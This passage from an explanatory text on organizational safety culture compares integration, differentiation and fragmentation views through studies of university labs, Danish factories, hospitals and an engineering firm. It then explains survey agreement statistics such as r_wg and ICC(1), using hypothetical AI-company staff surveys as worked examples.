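The most detailed of these studies took place at an American research university that the researchers call Eastern. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected its laboratories for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The agency and the university considered all but one of them minor. The agency saw the main failure as a lack of consistency and accountability, since practices varied enormously between laboratories and nobody could say who was responsible for what. In 2001 the university agreed to set up a single system for managing hazards within five years.

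*Why do biologists and chemists do safety differently?* (Silbey, 2022) examines how scientists responded. According to an earlier version of the chapter, *Why do laws need to be practical?*, Silbey and her assistants spent six years interviewing scientists and administrators, collecting documents, and attending the meetings where committees designed the system. They also spent at least three months in each of more than twenty laboratories.

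The researchers expected responses to depend on how dangerous a laboratory's work was, how tightly its head ran it, and its past record. They did not expect the academic discipline to matter. But the biology and chemistry departments responded very differently, even though they occupied adjoining buildings, used many of the same hazardous materials, and together produced about 70 percent of the campus's hazardous waste.

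The biologists first treated the system as an interruption, saying their students had research to do. At one meeting a professor asked, "Why don't we just tell them that we don't want to do this?" The others laughed because it had not occurred to them that the university could refuse. The chemists said they already handled safety, and did it better than the inspectors. One chemist told a biologist, "We can't be scientists in one way and environmental citizens in another."

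| Question | Biologists | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Who should oversee safety in the department? | Someone with the authority of the central administration, who could stand up to senior professors | A member of the department, who would understand its materials and have its respect |
| How should inspections work? | Central staff could take part and use the university's standard form | The department's own committee should inspect, using its own form |
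| Should each laboratory display a list of basic rules? | Yes, above every sink | No, since hazards differ and people would ignore any rule that was not on the list |
| Who should train students and keep records? | The central safety office | The department |

Silbey offers several explanations. Chemists have worked with fumes and fire for centuries, and their laboratories had chimneys, and later fume hoods, to carry gases away. They also have old ties to industry. One chemist did not want to be embarrassed when students went to work at DuPont, a chemical company with a strict safety program. Modern molecular biology dates from the 1970s, when new techniques for combining DNA alarmed the public, and specialists from outside the laboratory came to handle much of the field's safety work.

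The departments also organized their work differently. Biology laboratories had permanent managers and technicians, so a professor could hand safety tasks to someone else. Chemistry laboratories relied on students and postdoctoral researchers who soon moved on, and each professor dealt with them directly. Biologists also often bought standard kits for routine steps and took the chemistry inside them for granted, whereas chemists studied and controlled such reactions themselves.

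These explanations are plausible, but the chemists may also have been defending their independence. They had set up their own inspections after a 1990 federal rule allowed laboratories to write their own safety plans, and a central system threatened that arrangement. A university attorney thought some of their resistance was posturing. Occupational pride and self-interest can be hard to tell apart, because a group that believes only its members understand the work will want to control it.

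The university eventually let the departments differ. Each got its own safety coordinator and a partner in the central office, and everyone assumed that the central partner would lead in biology and the department's coordinator in chemistry. The chemists carried out one of their two yearly inspections without the central staff. The university passed the EPA's audit, and later inspections found similar numbers of faults in both departments. The two departments therefore achieved similar compliance with different cultures, although the inspections measured rule breaches, not injuries.

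Rank and status also divided the university. Drawing on the same fieldwork, Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, found that what professors considered academic freedom looked like mismanagement to regulators. The university had to write a policy stating what would happen to people who broke the rules. The first draft was about three pages long. After hundreds of hours of negotiation among academic leaders, an attorney, safety staff and laboratory representatives, it grew to twelve pages, mostly through added qualifications, general principles and lists of duties. According to Huising and Silbey, the finished system shielded professors from many of the consequences it was supposed to create.

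### How common the pattern is, and who drew the boundaries

Ethnography cannot show how many firms have several safety cultures, because each study covers only one or a few organizations, none chosen at random. Eastern had just settled a case with a regulator, and the Danish manufacturers had volunteered because they wanted new ideas for preventing accidents. *From crew to country?* makes the widest comparison here, between the carpenter study and four other Danish ethnographies covering ten companies. The studies found 25 different safety cultures, but researchers who look for several cultures may be more likely to find them.

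Ethnographers reply that they are trying to find out how something happens, not how often. Silbey concedes that Eastern is a rich and unusual university, but she argues that the value of a case depends less on whether it is typical than on whether the links between its events make sense. A single well-documented case can also refute a general claim. If two departments under one president treat the same rules differently for years, then an organization does not necessarily have one safety culture.

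Researchers can then use surveys to look for the same pattern elsewhere. *Evidence from Safety Culture that Risk Perception is Culturally Determined* (Cooper, 1997) consistently found that occupational groups perceived risk differently in surveys of 1,325 people in manufacturing, chemicals and food. Silbey sent a questionnaire to safety managers at several hundred American universities and received 177 replies. Safety procedures were more firmly established in laboratories where the chemistry department was heavily involved in safety policy, whether or not biology was too. This fits the finding at Eastern, but the answers came from safety managers, not scientists.

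A more awkward objection is that the observer may have drawn the boundaries between subcultures. Martin complained that integration researchers define culture as what people share and then find agreement. Differentiation researchers can make the opposite mistake by treating every difference as a boundary between cultures. The 28 carpenters had one common culture and four overlapping ones, but another observer might have counted two or six.

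Van Maanen and Barley argue that the group boundaries that matter are the ones members draw themselves, and that an outsider can discover them only by spending time with the group. In the port of Gloucester, Massachusetts, the traditional fishermen divided themselves into two groups that did not work together or mix socially, though a census taker would have recorded them all as fishermen. In *Ethnography as Work* (2011), Van Maanen again defends the view that ethnographers can capture how members experience their working lives. On this argument, using a questionnaire also imposes boundaries, because someone has to decide in advance which departments or job titles to compare.

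The reply works well for Eastern. Anyone could check that the biologists and chemists belonged to real departments, called themselves by those names, and insisted on different coordinators and inspection forms. The split also surprised the researchers, so they are unlikely to have imposed it. But department meetings may have made each side look more united than it was. Silbey mentions a few biologists who sounded like chemists, and chemists who sounded like biologists, whose views their departments' positions did not reflect.

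It works less well for the Danish factories. "Production", "Welfare" and "Master" are the researchers' metaphors, the cultures cut across ranks, and there is no list of members. Annette Kamp gathered the material for the 2001 report, including the interviews, but Richter then took over the project, named the cultures and wrote the report. Richter had the impression that discussing the cultures with people in the firms made them more willing to work on safety, which suggests that they found the descriptions useful. A stricter test would be to have two researchers independently sort the speakers in the same interviews into groups, and see how far the groups matched.

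## The case that cultures are ambiguous and shifting

If two researchers group the same interviews differently, one of them may have made mistakes, or the workplace may have no stable groups. People who hold the fragmentation view would expect the latter, because they think that people who agree on one question may disagree on the next.

### Agreement that forms around issues

*Cultures in Organizations* compares a fragmented culture to a web in which each person is a point and each new issue connects a different set of points. Two technicians might agree about staffing and disagree about overtime, while a third has never heard of either issue. Departments and professions still exist, but how much they matter to a person depends on the issue. Someone who is an engineer, a union member, a parent and a newcomer may think as an engineer about a faulty valve and as a parent about night shifts.

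The Peace Corps, an American program that sends volunteers to developing countries, is an example of such shifting connections. Martin (2002), in *Organizational Culture: Mapping the Terrain*, describes volunteers in Africa who worked on separate projects such as irrigation, sanitation and bridges. For a time, many of them worried about how to teach, because village elders were reluctant to build new wells or cook unfamiliar grains. This shared concern connected them loosely, then passed without producing agreement on what to do. Concern spread in a similar way when one country faced political violence, though many volunteers could not tell whether the threat was a sign of progress or decline.

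Stevenson and Bartunek give firmer evidence from an American school, where they mapped who talked to whom. They found no clearly defined cliques. The staff's social circles overlapped so much that no circle could easily develop its own viewpoint. But they also found that teachers and some other staff resented the administrators, so people can share a grievance without forming a clique.

Ambiguity can come from a rule that is vague, or so complicated that few people understand it, and more information can clear up both problems. It can also come from a paradox, which more information can't resolve. The hospital social workers in one study, for example, believed they should press for changes on behalf of patients, but they had to go along with the hospital's system to be taken seriously.

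The most serious case in *Cultures in Organizations* is the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. In thick fog, the crew of a KLM plane started down the runway and radioed, "we are now at takeoff". Neither the controllers nor the crew of a Pan Am plane still on the runway were sure what this meant. KLM's flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. Nobody in the cockpit objected further, and the planes collided about 13 seconds later.

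The crash shows that ambiguity can be deadly, but it is weaker evidence that cultures are fragmented, because we cannot tell from one unclear radio message whether an airline's pilots share stable norms. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's great prestige made it hard for his colleagues to imagine that he could be so wrong. That deference looks more like a stable norm than a shifting one.

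### One company read in three ways

OZCO is Martin's name for a large technology company that several management books praised for its strong culture. Employees there connected equality with casual dress and a single cafeteria. Martin and Debra Meyerson interviewed employees away from the office, where they felt free to speak frankly, and then read the same material from each of the three points of view.

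| What employees described | Integration reading | Differentiation reading | Fragmentation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open offices | They reduce differences of status and encourage contact | Engineers have higher partitions than marketing staff | The purpose and effects of the open plan are unclear |
| Special benefits, such as better equipment | They go to the people whose work requires them | They depend on a manager's influence and spare budget | The norms for distributing them are unclear |
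| Talk of the company as a "family" | Colleagues know and care about one another | "Daddy" makes the decisions and is paid more | Employees wonder whether the company really cares |
| Voluntary time off | Everyone can take part, and the company avoids mass layoffs | It affects some employees more than others | Employees are unsure how the policy works in practice |

The same employee can give more than one of the three readings. An employee named Stuart gave an integration account when he said that people got better equipment if they had a reason to need it. Later he gave a differentiation account of the same practice, saying that his group got extra benefits when his manager had money left over.

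Even a single anecdote could support all three readings. When someone asked OZCO's president what the company did to help women with children, he mentioned an employee who was very important to a product launch and had arranged to have her Caesarean in time to be ready for it. The president presented this as a story about a company that accommodates mothers. A differentiation researcher would say the company was helping itself at the expense of the woman and her baby.

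For a fragmentation reading, Martin looked at how the story was worded and what it left out. The president had said "we have a young woman" rather than "we employ" one, which suggested to her an unusual degree of control. She rewrote the story with a man having heart bypass surgery and found that it no longer made sense. She concluded that the original rested on unstated assumptions about gender.

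### Whether evidence can favor one view

Martin regards the views as lenses, each revealing what ordinary sight misses, so she does not conclude that one of these readings is correct. In her terms, there is no "integrated culture" or "fragmented culture", only a culture seen from one of these views. An observer may find one view easier to see than the others, and Martin calls this the observer's "home" perspective. Her own home perspectives are differentiation and fragmentation.

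Martin learned this partly from a mistake. A Stanford professor taught a seminar in which he declined to set topics and handed out the syllabus at the last meeting. Martin described it to her own students as a good example of ambiguity, but some who had attended it corrected her. The seminar had two camps, one that enjoyed open-ended theory and one that wanted solutions to practical problems. Another student pointed out that nearly everyone took it for granted that the professor, the one much older person in the room, was always listened to and would assign the grades.

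The anecdote shows that an observer can miss things, but not that all views are equally accurate. The students corrected Martin with facts that she could have checked. *The Style and Structure of Cultures in Organizations* gives a more modest reason to expect that no view will win. If all researchers used quantitative methods and disagreed only about theory, an experiment or a large archival study might prove a particular argument false. Because so much of the research is qualitative, the dispute is unlikely to be settled this way, though it could be in principle.

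Others treat the views as descriptions of real differences between organizations. Howard-Grenville, Bertels and Boren hold that cultures vary in how integrated or differentiated they are, and that some organizations may be entirely fragmented. Martin replies that anyone who looks hard enough will always find evidence for all three views. If so, finding such evidence in a company reveals very little about it, because it could be found in any other company too.

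A statement made with the help of a lens can be false, even though the lens itself cannot. The claim about OZCO's partitions would be false if engineers and marketing staff had partitions of the same height. The differentiation reading of the president's story would be much weaker if the woman had chosen the date of her operation for her own reasons. Martin herself relies on testable findings. She and a colleague found that companies praised for strong cultures had more women and minorities clustered in lower-level jobs than randomly chosen firms in the same industries did, and she presents this as a fact about the companies rather than about her lens.

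Researchers can also measure fragmentation. Suppose they ask 100 employees of an AI company whether an unclear test result should delay a release and whether the company should publish the result, and 50 say yes to each question. If the company has two fixed camps, the same 50 people may say yes both times. If answers to the two questions are unrelated, only about 25 people will say yes to both. Most companies would probably fall in between, and repeating the survey with more issues over several months could show how stable the camps were. Martin might object that this reduces culture to a variable, but it would make the fragmentation view falsifiable.

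### Attitudes, design and power

Martin's other complaint about the integration view is that it silences dissent. Sociologists of safety have developed a similar criticism. Silbey distinguishes three conceptions of culture in what people write about safety:

- **Attitude.** Culture consists of individual attitudes and behavior, which researchers can measure and which cause safe or unsafe results. The psychologist James Reason described an ideal safety culture as an "engine" that drives a system toward safety whoever is in charge.
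- **Engineered organization.** Culture is a product of how the organization is designed, so managers can build a safer one.
- **Emergent and indeterminate.** People create culture as they deal with one another, and it shapes what they do next. They disagree about what it means, so nobody can rely on it as a tool for preventing accidents.

Silbey defends the emergent conception. It resembles the fragmentation view, although she also stresses lasting conflicts of interest, which fit the differentiation view better. She objects that the other two conceptions of safety culture leave out power and competing interests.

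Her best example is the disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. A spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, one of the company's plants in West Virginia had a similar accident. Federal inspectors had earlier found the plant in good working order, but after the accident they cited hundreds of longstanding violations. Explaining Bhopal by Indian attitudes had therefore missed problems the company also had in the United States, and nobody had counted lax inspection as part of the safety culture.

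Another of her examples is less convincing. She says the judge who led the inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction train crash in London, which killed 35 people, directed his recommendations at the laborers and not at management. But he called for better recruitment and training and an end to excessive overtime, all of which managers control.

In a related argument, the Norwegian researcher Stian Antonsen complained in a 2009 article that safety researchers rarely discuss power, and that this omission makes organizations look more harmonious than they are. Dekker and Nyce (2013) add in *There is safety in power, or power in safety* that when safety researchers do discuss power, they usually treat it as a possession, and so propose giving more of it to people at the bottom. For example, hospitals train junior staff to question surgeons, but trainee surgeons still need letters of recommendation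 from those same surgeons.

Power also affects who gets to explain an accident. After two Boeing 737 crashes, the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. According to Dekker and Nyce, the cause turned out to be a part in the rudder system that was very expensive to fix. If an inquiry had accepted the manufacturer's account, anyone who later studied the airlines' "safety culture" would have started from a false record.

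In *Revisiting the issue of power in safety research*, Antonsen and Almklov (2019) draw attention to interactions between groups, because differences in expertise and language affect how the groups handle poorly defined safety problems.

These arguments give good reason to distrust apparent agreement. If a junior engineer says nothing when a director asks for objections, the minute-taker will record a consensus. But the arguments do not show that cultures are fragmented. Differences in rank tend to last, so they are as likely to produce stable groups as shifting ones. The argument about power also becomes untestable if its supporters attribute every case of agreement to fear. Interviewing people privately, as Martin and Meyerson did, is a partial check. If employees say the same things away from their managers, fear is a less likely explanation.

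### An engineering firm studied from all three views

Taylor and Goates (2017), in *Rope or Elephant's Tail*, applied all three views to "N-Company," an employee-owned engineering firm based in Ohio that designed and maintained transportation structures. The firm had 148 employees in six offices. The researchers received 124 usable survey responses and analyzed 19 interviews, including at least two from every office.

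The survey asked employees how well 36 values described the firm, on a scale from 1 (very uncharacteristic) to 7 (extremely characteristic). The researchers grouped most of the answers into six broader values. Attention to detail and integrity had the highest averages (both 5.6), and innovation had the lowest (3.9), although the firm advertised a tradition of "integrity and innovation". In interviews, the researchers asked for the firm's three most important values. Of the 50 values people named, 19 concerned detail, 15 concerned integrity, and none concerned innovation. From an integration view, N-Company had a clear culture of careful, honest work.

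But when interviewers asked how their offices differed, employees described "fiefdoms" and said that the staff manual applied only to Ohio. One complained that the Florida office would do as it liked regardless of how the management committee voted. An employee who described six fiefdoms also named three values that all six shared, and so saw both unity and division.

When the researchers looked for fragmentation, they found contradictions about the value on which employees seemed most united. One employee said nothing was finished until a suitably qualified colleague had checked it in detail, but another said some jobs went out without a thorough check, largely because of time pressure. Seventeen people saw a difference between formal policy and informal practice, and ten of them gave an example. The researchers found no pattern by office or rank in who held these beliefs.

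The contradiction about checking is probably the most useful result for safety. Managers would not have learned from a high average score for attention to detail that some work left the office without a full check.

The study is less useful for deciding how fragmented the firm was. The researchers sorted interview statements into three categories chosen in advance, one for each view, so they were likely to find some evidence for all three. They interviewed only two people from each of the five smaller offices, and ten examples are too few to rule out a pattern by office. Taylor and Goates acknowledge that some contradictions may also have arisen because employees knew little about what happened elsewhere. Because they studied the firm at a single point in time, they could not observe people changing sides. A researcher followed the Danish carpenters over a longer period, so that study is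 better evidence that views of risk shift.

### What managers can do with it

A manager could accept all this and still object that it offers nothing to act on. *Cultures in Organizations* describes a management class in which a lecturer pointed out that managers do not always know what to do, and a student replied, "Managers are paid to know what to do." An integration researcher can recommend clearer leadership, and a differentiation researcher can identify the departments that need to talk, but someone who says that agreement is temporary and meanings are uncertain seems to recommend nothing. The book concedes that fragmentation studies seldom offer clear prescriptions, and that people who face ambiguity often end up doing nothing.

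The best reply is that managers should ask about issues instead of groups. At N-Company, they could ask whether a drawing may leave the office without a full check when a deadline is close, and who decides. They would need to ask engineers in all six offices, since nobody had traced the problem to one of them. The remedy might be a rule that no drawing leaves without a second signature, or permission to miss the deadline. The firm could adopt either without deciding whether it has one culture or six. Similarly, an airport can settle what "at takeoff" means without deciding whether pilots and controllers share a culture.

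Managers need not remove every ambiguity. Martin imagines a firm where some employees count small product improvements as innovation and others count only radical changes. The difference may do no harm for years, until the firm ties bonuses to innovation and has to decide who deserves one. Similarly, employees of an AI company may use "safe enough" in different senses without trouble until they have to decide whether to release a model. Managers could sensibly start by clarifying the terms used in decisions where a misunderstanding could injure someone or have irreversible effects.

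The approach takes more work than an annual survey of departments, because managers have to keep asking as the issues change. It also gives power to whoever writes the questions. Executives who don't want to discuss deadlines can leave them out, so employees need a way to add their own issues, preferably anonymously.

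## How surveys measure agreement within and between groups

Companies usually measure safety climate by asking employees to rate a list of statements, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaging the answers. The average doesn't show whether employees agree. If half the staff answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is 3, even though nobody chose 3. Researchers therefore check how closely a group's members agree, and whether they agree with one another more than with people in other groups, before treating the average as a fact about the group.

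### When individual answers may be averaged

Researchers who average climate scores assume that a team has a climate and that its members experience it in much the same way. Each answer is then an imperfect reading of the same thing, and averaging cancels out some of the errors. Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, contrast this with properties such as age diversity, which researchers calculate from members' ages without expecting the ages to match. An average climate score is valid only if members agree reasonably well, but a measure of how much they disagree does not require this.

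The wording of a question affects how much agreement a survey finds. People responding to "I would report an unclear test result" describe themselves, whereas people responding to "People in my team would report an unclear test result" describe something they have all had a chance to observe. People tend to agree more on the second type of question. Researchers who compared "Can you influence your work pace?" with "Can your team influence its work pace?" found that the two types can also measure different things.

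Agreement can also depend on whether a question is about the company, the team or the supervisor. Employees who are asked only about top management are all rating the same few people, so they may agree even if their own supervisors behave very differently. A survey meant to detect subcultures needs questions about what happens locally.

### Agreement within a group

The most common measure of agreement within a group is r_wg:

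r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the group's answers, which increases as the answers spread out, and σ² is the variance that random answering would produce. Researchers usually assume that someone answering at random is equally likely to choose any option. Under this assumption, *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) gives σ² as (A² − 1)/12 for A options, which is 2 on a five-point scale.

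Suppose five people in a team of ten answer 5, four answer 4 and one answers 3. The variance is about 0.5, so r_wg is about 0.75. r_wg would be 1 if everyone gave the same answer, and 0 if the answers were as spread out as random ones.

A team whose answers split evenly between 1 and 5 has a variance of about 4, which makes r_wg about −1. The researchers who introduced the statistic in 1984 attributed negative values to sampling error, and the usual advice is to reset them to 0. O'Neill objects that this discards useful information. After the reset, a team with two opposed camps gets the same score as a team whose members answered at random.

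### Differences between groups

Since r_wg describes one group at a time, it cannot show whether groups differ. For that, researchers use an intraclass correlation, ICC(1):

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

In this formula, k is the number of people in each group. If all groups are the same size, MSW (the mean square within groups) is the average of the variances inside the groups, and MSB (the mean square between groups) is k times the variance of the groups' averages. The result estimates the share of variation in individual answers that group membership explains, so a value of 0.20 means about a fifth.

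The formula subtracts MSW because group averages always differ a little by chance. If a company assigned employees to teams at random, MSB would be about equal to MSW, and ICC(1) would be close to 0.

A low ICC(1) can mean that people disagree within their groups, but it can also mean that the groups are all alike. Researchers therefore also need to look at r_wg.

### Three companies with the same average

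Suppose three AI companies each have four teams of ten people, one each for research, product, policy and safety. Everyone rates the statement "An unclear safety test is a good enough reason to delay a release", and each company's average is 3.4.

At the united company, each team averages about 3.4 and the variance inside each team is 0.5. At the divided company, the safety team averages 4.4, policy 4.2, research 2.6 and product 2.4, and the variance inside each team is again 0.5. At the scattered company, answers vary as much overall as at the divided company, but the teams differ only by chance.

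| | United | Divided | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company average | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Variance inside each team | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 1.3 |
| Variance across the company | about 0.5 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |
| r_wg inside each team | 0.75 | 0.75 | about 0.35 |
| r_wg across the company | about 0.75 | about 0.35 | about 0.35 |
| ICC(1) | near 0 | about 0.68 | near 0 |
| View it resembles | Integration | Differentiation | Fragmentation |

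At the divided company, the variance of the four team averages is 1.09, so MSB is 10.9. ICC(1) is therefore (10.9 − 0.5) / (10.9 + 9 × 0.5), or about 0.68. The variance of all forty answers is 1.3, which gives a company-wide r_wg of 1 − 1.3/2, or 0.35.

A director who saw only the average could not tell the three companies apart. With the company-wide r_wg, the director could identify the united company, and with ICC(1), could tell the divided company from the scattered one.

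Shuffling the forty employees of each company into four random teams would also show the difference. At the divided company, the variance inside the teams would rise from 0.5 to about 1.3, because each new team would mix cautious and impatient people. At the other two companies, the variance inside the teams would barely change.

The scattered company is the least certain match. Under the fragmentation view, agreement shifts from issue to issue, which one question asked once cannot show. The company could also have two stable camps that cut across its teams, such as newcomers and veterans. Employees at the united company may agree only because people throughout the industry would give the same answer. To find out whether the company has a climate of its own, a researcher would have to survey other companies too.

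Real surveys rarely produce such a clear division. Nijstad and colleagues examined 104 papers on teams from five leading journals, published between 2016 and 2020. For variables that researchers expected team members to agree on, the average r_wg was 0.88 and the average ICC(1) was 0.25. So even in published research, team membership typically explained only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers.

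### Work groups within factories

Zohar and Luria (2005), *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, is one of the largest tests of safety climate at two levels. It covered 3,952 production workers in 401 work groups at 36 small and medium-sized factories, which made metal products, food, plastics and chemicals. Each worker answered 27 questions about top management and 27 about their direct supervisor. Because many of the questions overlapped, the researchers kept only 16 from each set for their analysis. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random times and recorded how much of the behavior they saw was safe.

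| | Questions about top management, by factory | Questions about the direct superior, by work group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Median r_wg (range) | 0.84 (0.56 to 0.97) | 0.80 (0.60 to 0.98) |
| Average standard deviation of workers' scores | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| ICC(1) | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Workers across a whole factory agreed about top management at least as well as the ten or so members of a work group agreed about their own supervisor, which gives some support to the integration view. However, the ICC(1) values are only approximate. The study's own test of differences between work groups implies a value of about 0.29 rather than 0.17.

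Work groups in the same factory also differed. The standard deviation of the group averages within a factory was typically 0.60. If the groups had differed only by chance, it would have been about 0.28, given the number of workers in each group and the spread of their answers.

Zohar and Luria attribute the differences to supervisors' discretion. Written procedures cannot cover every situation, and a supervisor may tell workers to ignore certain safety rules whenever production falls behind. But company policy limits this discretion, so a factory's climate and the climates of its groups should be positively correlated. The correlation was 0.41.

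The factory's climate predicted how safely a group behaved, but it did not significantly improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for the group's own climate. Top management's priorities therefore seem to affect behavior mainly through supervisors. Zohar and Luria suggest this is because a supervisor's praise or criticism is frequent and immediate, while a pay raise or annual review is distant and uncertain. The study was not an experiment, so something else could have influenced both climate and behavior. However, trained observers recorded the behavior, which makes the result more convincing than one based on workers' own reports.

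The study also measured *climate strength*, which is how closely members of a group agree about their climate, whether that climate is good or bad. A crew can have a strong but dangerous climate if all its members believe that speed comes first. Zohar and Luria measured climate strength with the standard deviation of the workers' scores, reversing the sign so that a higher number meant more agreement. They preferred this measure to r_wg because it requires no assumption about how people would answer at random.

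They expected work groups to differ less from each other in factories where workers agreed about top management, and in factories where the work was routine and tightly governed by procedures. Variation between groups was negatively correlated with both, as expected (−0.19 and −0.24), but the correlations were weak, and with only 36 factories they could easily be due to chance.

Of the groups whose climate differed greatly from their factory's, 84 percent had a better climate than the factory. Zohar and Luria infer that top managers tolerate supervisors who are stricter than company policy more readily than those who are laxer. This is plausible but fits poorly with the averages, because workers rated supervisors lower overall than top management. The questions about supervisors and top management also differed, so a 4 on one set may not mean the same as a 4 on the other.

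### Nurses, physicians and hospital units

Hospitals are useful for testing the differentiation view because people from several professions care for the same patients. Thomas, Sexton and Helmreich (2003), in *Discrepant attitudes about teamwork among critical care nurses and physicians*, surveyed 90 physicians and 230 nurses in eight intensive care units at six hospitals in the Houston area. They found that 73 percent of physicians rated collaboration and communication with nurses as high or very high, but only 33 percent of nurses rated collaboration and communication with physicians that way. Nurses were also more likely to report that it was hard to speak up and that disagreements were not properly resolved.

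If the hospitals had pooled the answers, about 44 percent of staff would have rated collaboration highly, a figure that describes neither profession. The pooled figure would also have depended on how many people from each profession replied. The response rate was 71 percent among nurses and 40 percent among physicians. With equal numbers of replies from each profession, the pooled figure would have been 53 percent.

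The gap does not prove that the two professions saw the same events differently. Physicians rated nurses and nurses rated physicians, so both could have been accurate if nurses were the better collaborators. Either way, a hospital that wants its nurses to raise concerns needs to know that many find it difficult.

Units in the same hospital can differ as well. For *Perceptions of safety culture vary across the intensive care units*, Huang, Clermont and colleagues (2007) surveyed everyone who worked in four intensive care units at one hospital, and 318 of 453 people replied. The survey covered six topics, including teamwork, management and safety climate, each scored from 0 to 100. Average scores ranged from 43.4 to 74.9 across all units and topics, so the gap between units on any one topic was smaller. The units differed significantly on every topic except how well staff recognized the effects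 of stress, which was poor in all four.

The researchers also asked the units' nursing directors to guess how their staff had answered. The directors tended to guess too high, especially on teamwork, which every director overestimated, by an average of 16 percent. The group was small, but the result suggests that assessing a company by interviewing its managers could be misleading. Huang and colleagues concluded that an assessment based on a whole institution or on directors' opinions may be flawed.

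*Patient Safety Climate in 92 US Hospitals* (Singer et al., 2009) surveyed staff at a stratified random sample of hospitals and received 18,361 completed surveys, a response rate of 52 percent. Overall, 17 percent of answers were inconsistent with a climate of safety. Emergency department staff reported a worse safety climate than staff elsewhere, and staff in nonclinical areas reported a better one. Nurses rated their unit's support for and recognition of safety efforts lower than physicians did, while physicians were slightly more afraid of being shamed.

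On the other aspects of climate, the difference between physicians and nurses depended on where they worked. This complicates dividing staff by profession, because nurses in different departments may have different views. The survey is better evidence about hospitals in general than about any one hospital. It sampled all senior managers and physicians but only a tenth of other staff, and received an average of about 200 replies per hospital.

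A later survey of 672 respondents, *Safety Culture in Australian Intensive Care Units* (2013), found a similar gap between professions. Physicians gave higher ratings than nurses for teamwork, safety climate, job satisfaction and working conditions. But nurse leaders rated working conditions and hospital management lower than bedside nurses did, so senior staff do not always give higher ratings.

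Differences between occupations also appear across employers. *Differences in Safety Climate Perception by Health Care Worker* analyzed data on 10,168 American health workers and found that dentists and self-employed people had more positive views of workplace safety. However, self-employed people are partly rating themselves. Occupations also face different hazards, so a gap in scores may reflect different conditions rather than different norms.

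In all these hospital studies, the researchers chose in advance which groups to compare. The results show that averages differ by profession and unit, but not that these are the most important divisions. A hospital's day and night staff might differ more, and researchers would miss this if they didn't ask about shifts.

### Finding groups from the answers

Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding groups from survey answers, without using the organization chart. The researcher assumes that the staff belong to a certain number of hidden groups, or classes, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A computer then finds the class sizes and patterns that make the actual answers most likely. Each person gets a probability of belonging to each class, such as 90 percent for one and 10 percent for another, rather than a firm assignment.

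Researchers don't know the number of classes beforehand, so they repeat the analysis with two classes, three, four and so on. Adding classes nearly always improves the fit to the answers, so they compare the results using a measure that penalizes complexity, most commonly the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better. They also check how clearly the model sorts people into classes and whether the smallest classes have enough members to be useful.

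If employees at the scattered company answered several questions, the method might identify twenty cautious people and twenty impatient ones spread evenly over the four teams. The company would then have two camps that comparing departments would not reveal. If no clear classes emerged, the fragmentation view would look more plausible.

*Using latent class cluster analysis to identify and profile organizational subclimates* (Stevenson, 2016) applied the method to safety climate at a multinational company with operations in more than 100 countries. The company invited about 8,000 of its roughly 85,000 employees to take part. Stevenson combined 15 questions about top management from Zohar and Luria's survey into three scores for how well managers enforced safety, promoted learning about it and communicated about it.

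Stevenson compared models with two to six classes and chose the one with five. The largest class had 658 of the 1,089 people in the analysis, so about 60 percent of respondents had a broadly similar view of the company. The other four classes had 188, 140, 61 and 42 members. This looks like a mixture of integration and differentiation.

The results call for caution because only about 17 percent of those invited are in the original data. Upper managers made up 57 percent of the final sample, so the study reveals little about front-line workers. Stevenson also removed 82 people with unusual combinations of answers because they interfered with another part of the analysis. This is common practice, but such people might make up a small subculture.

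The five classes may also be points on a single scale from dissatisfied to satisfied, which would be less interesting than five different ideas of what safety requires. When Zohar and Luria tested their questions, similar scores for enforcement, learning and communication had correlations above 0.80, so someone who gave managers a high score for one usually gave them a high score for the others.

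Even a clear class may not be a subculture in Van Maanen and Barley's sense, because its members may never have met. An employee in Brazil and another in Norway may give identical answers for unrelated reasons. A researcher could compare the classes with their members' job titles, locations and years of service, then interview some of them to find out whether they see themselves as a group.

### Why no cut-off is reliable

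Researchers have long treated an r_wg of 0.70 as the minimum for averaging a group's answers. O'Neill traces this rule largely to a 1987 telephone call and doubts that the inventors of r_wg meant people to follow it so strictly. *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* (LeBreton and Senter, 2008) proposed a graded scale, in which 0.51 to 0.70 is moderate agreement and 0.71 to 0.90 is strong. The scale is more flexible, but its boundaries are still conventions.

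A more serious problem is that the same number can mean different things. When a questionnaire has several questions, researchers usually use another version of r_wg:

r_wg(J) = J(1 − s²/σ²) / [J(1 − s²/σ²) + s²/σ²]

Here J is the number of questions and s² is the average variance of the answers to each. The result increases with J even if people agree no more closely. The divided company had a company-wide r_wg of 0.35 on one question. With ten questions of the same variance, the figure would be 0.84, which counts as strong agreement. A company whose teams answer very differently could therefore pass the usual test by using a longer questionnaire.

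The same applies to real surveys. In Zohar and Luria's study, the median factory had an r_wg(J) of 0.84 on 16 questions, which corresponds to an average variance of about 1.5 per question, compared with 2 for random answers. Workers agreed more than this variance suggests, because averaging each worker's 16 answers removes some of the noise, but less than most readers would infer from 0.84.

The r_wg value also depends on how random answers are assumed to be distributed. Suppose employees are reluctant to criticize their company and choose only 3, 4 or 5. Random answers among those three options would have a variance of about 0.67, not 2, and a team with a variance of 0.5 would have an r_wg of 0.25 instead of 0.75. Agreement also tends to look higher when scores are very high or very low, because answers near the end of a scale have less room to spread. This may be one reason groups with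 better climates also had stronger ones in Zohar and Luria's study.

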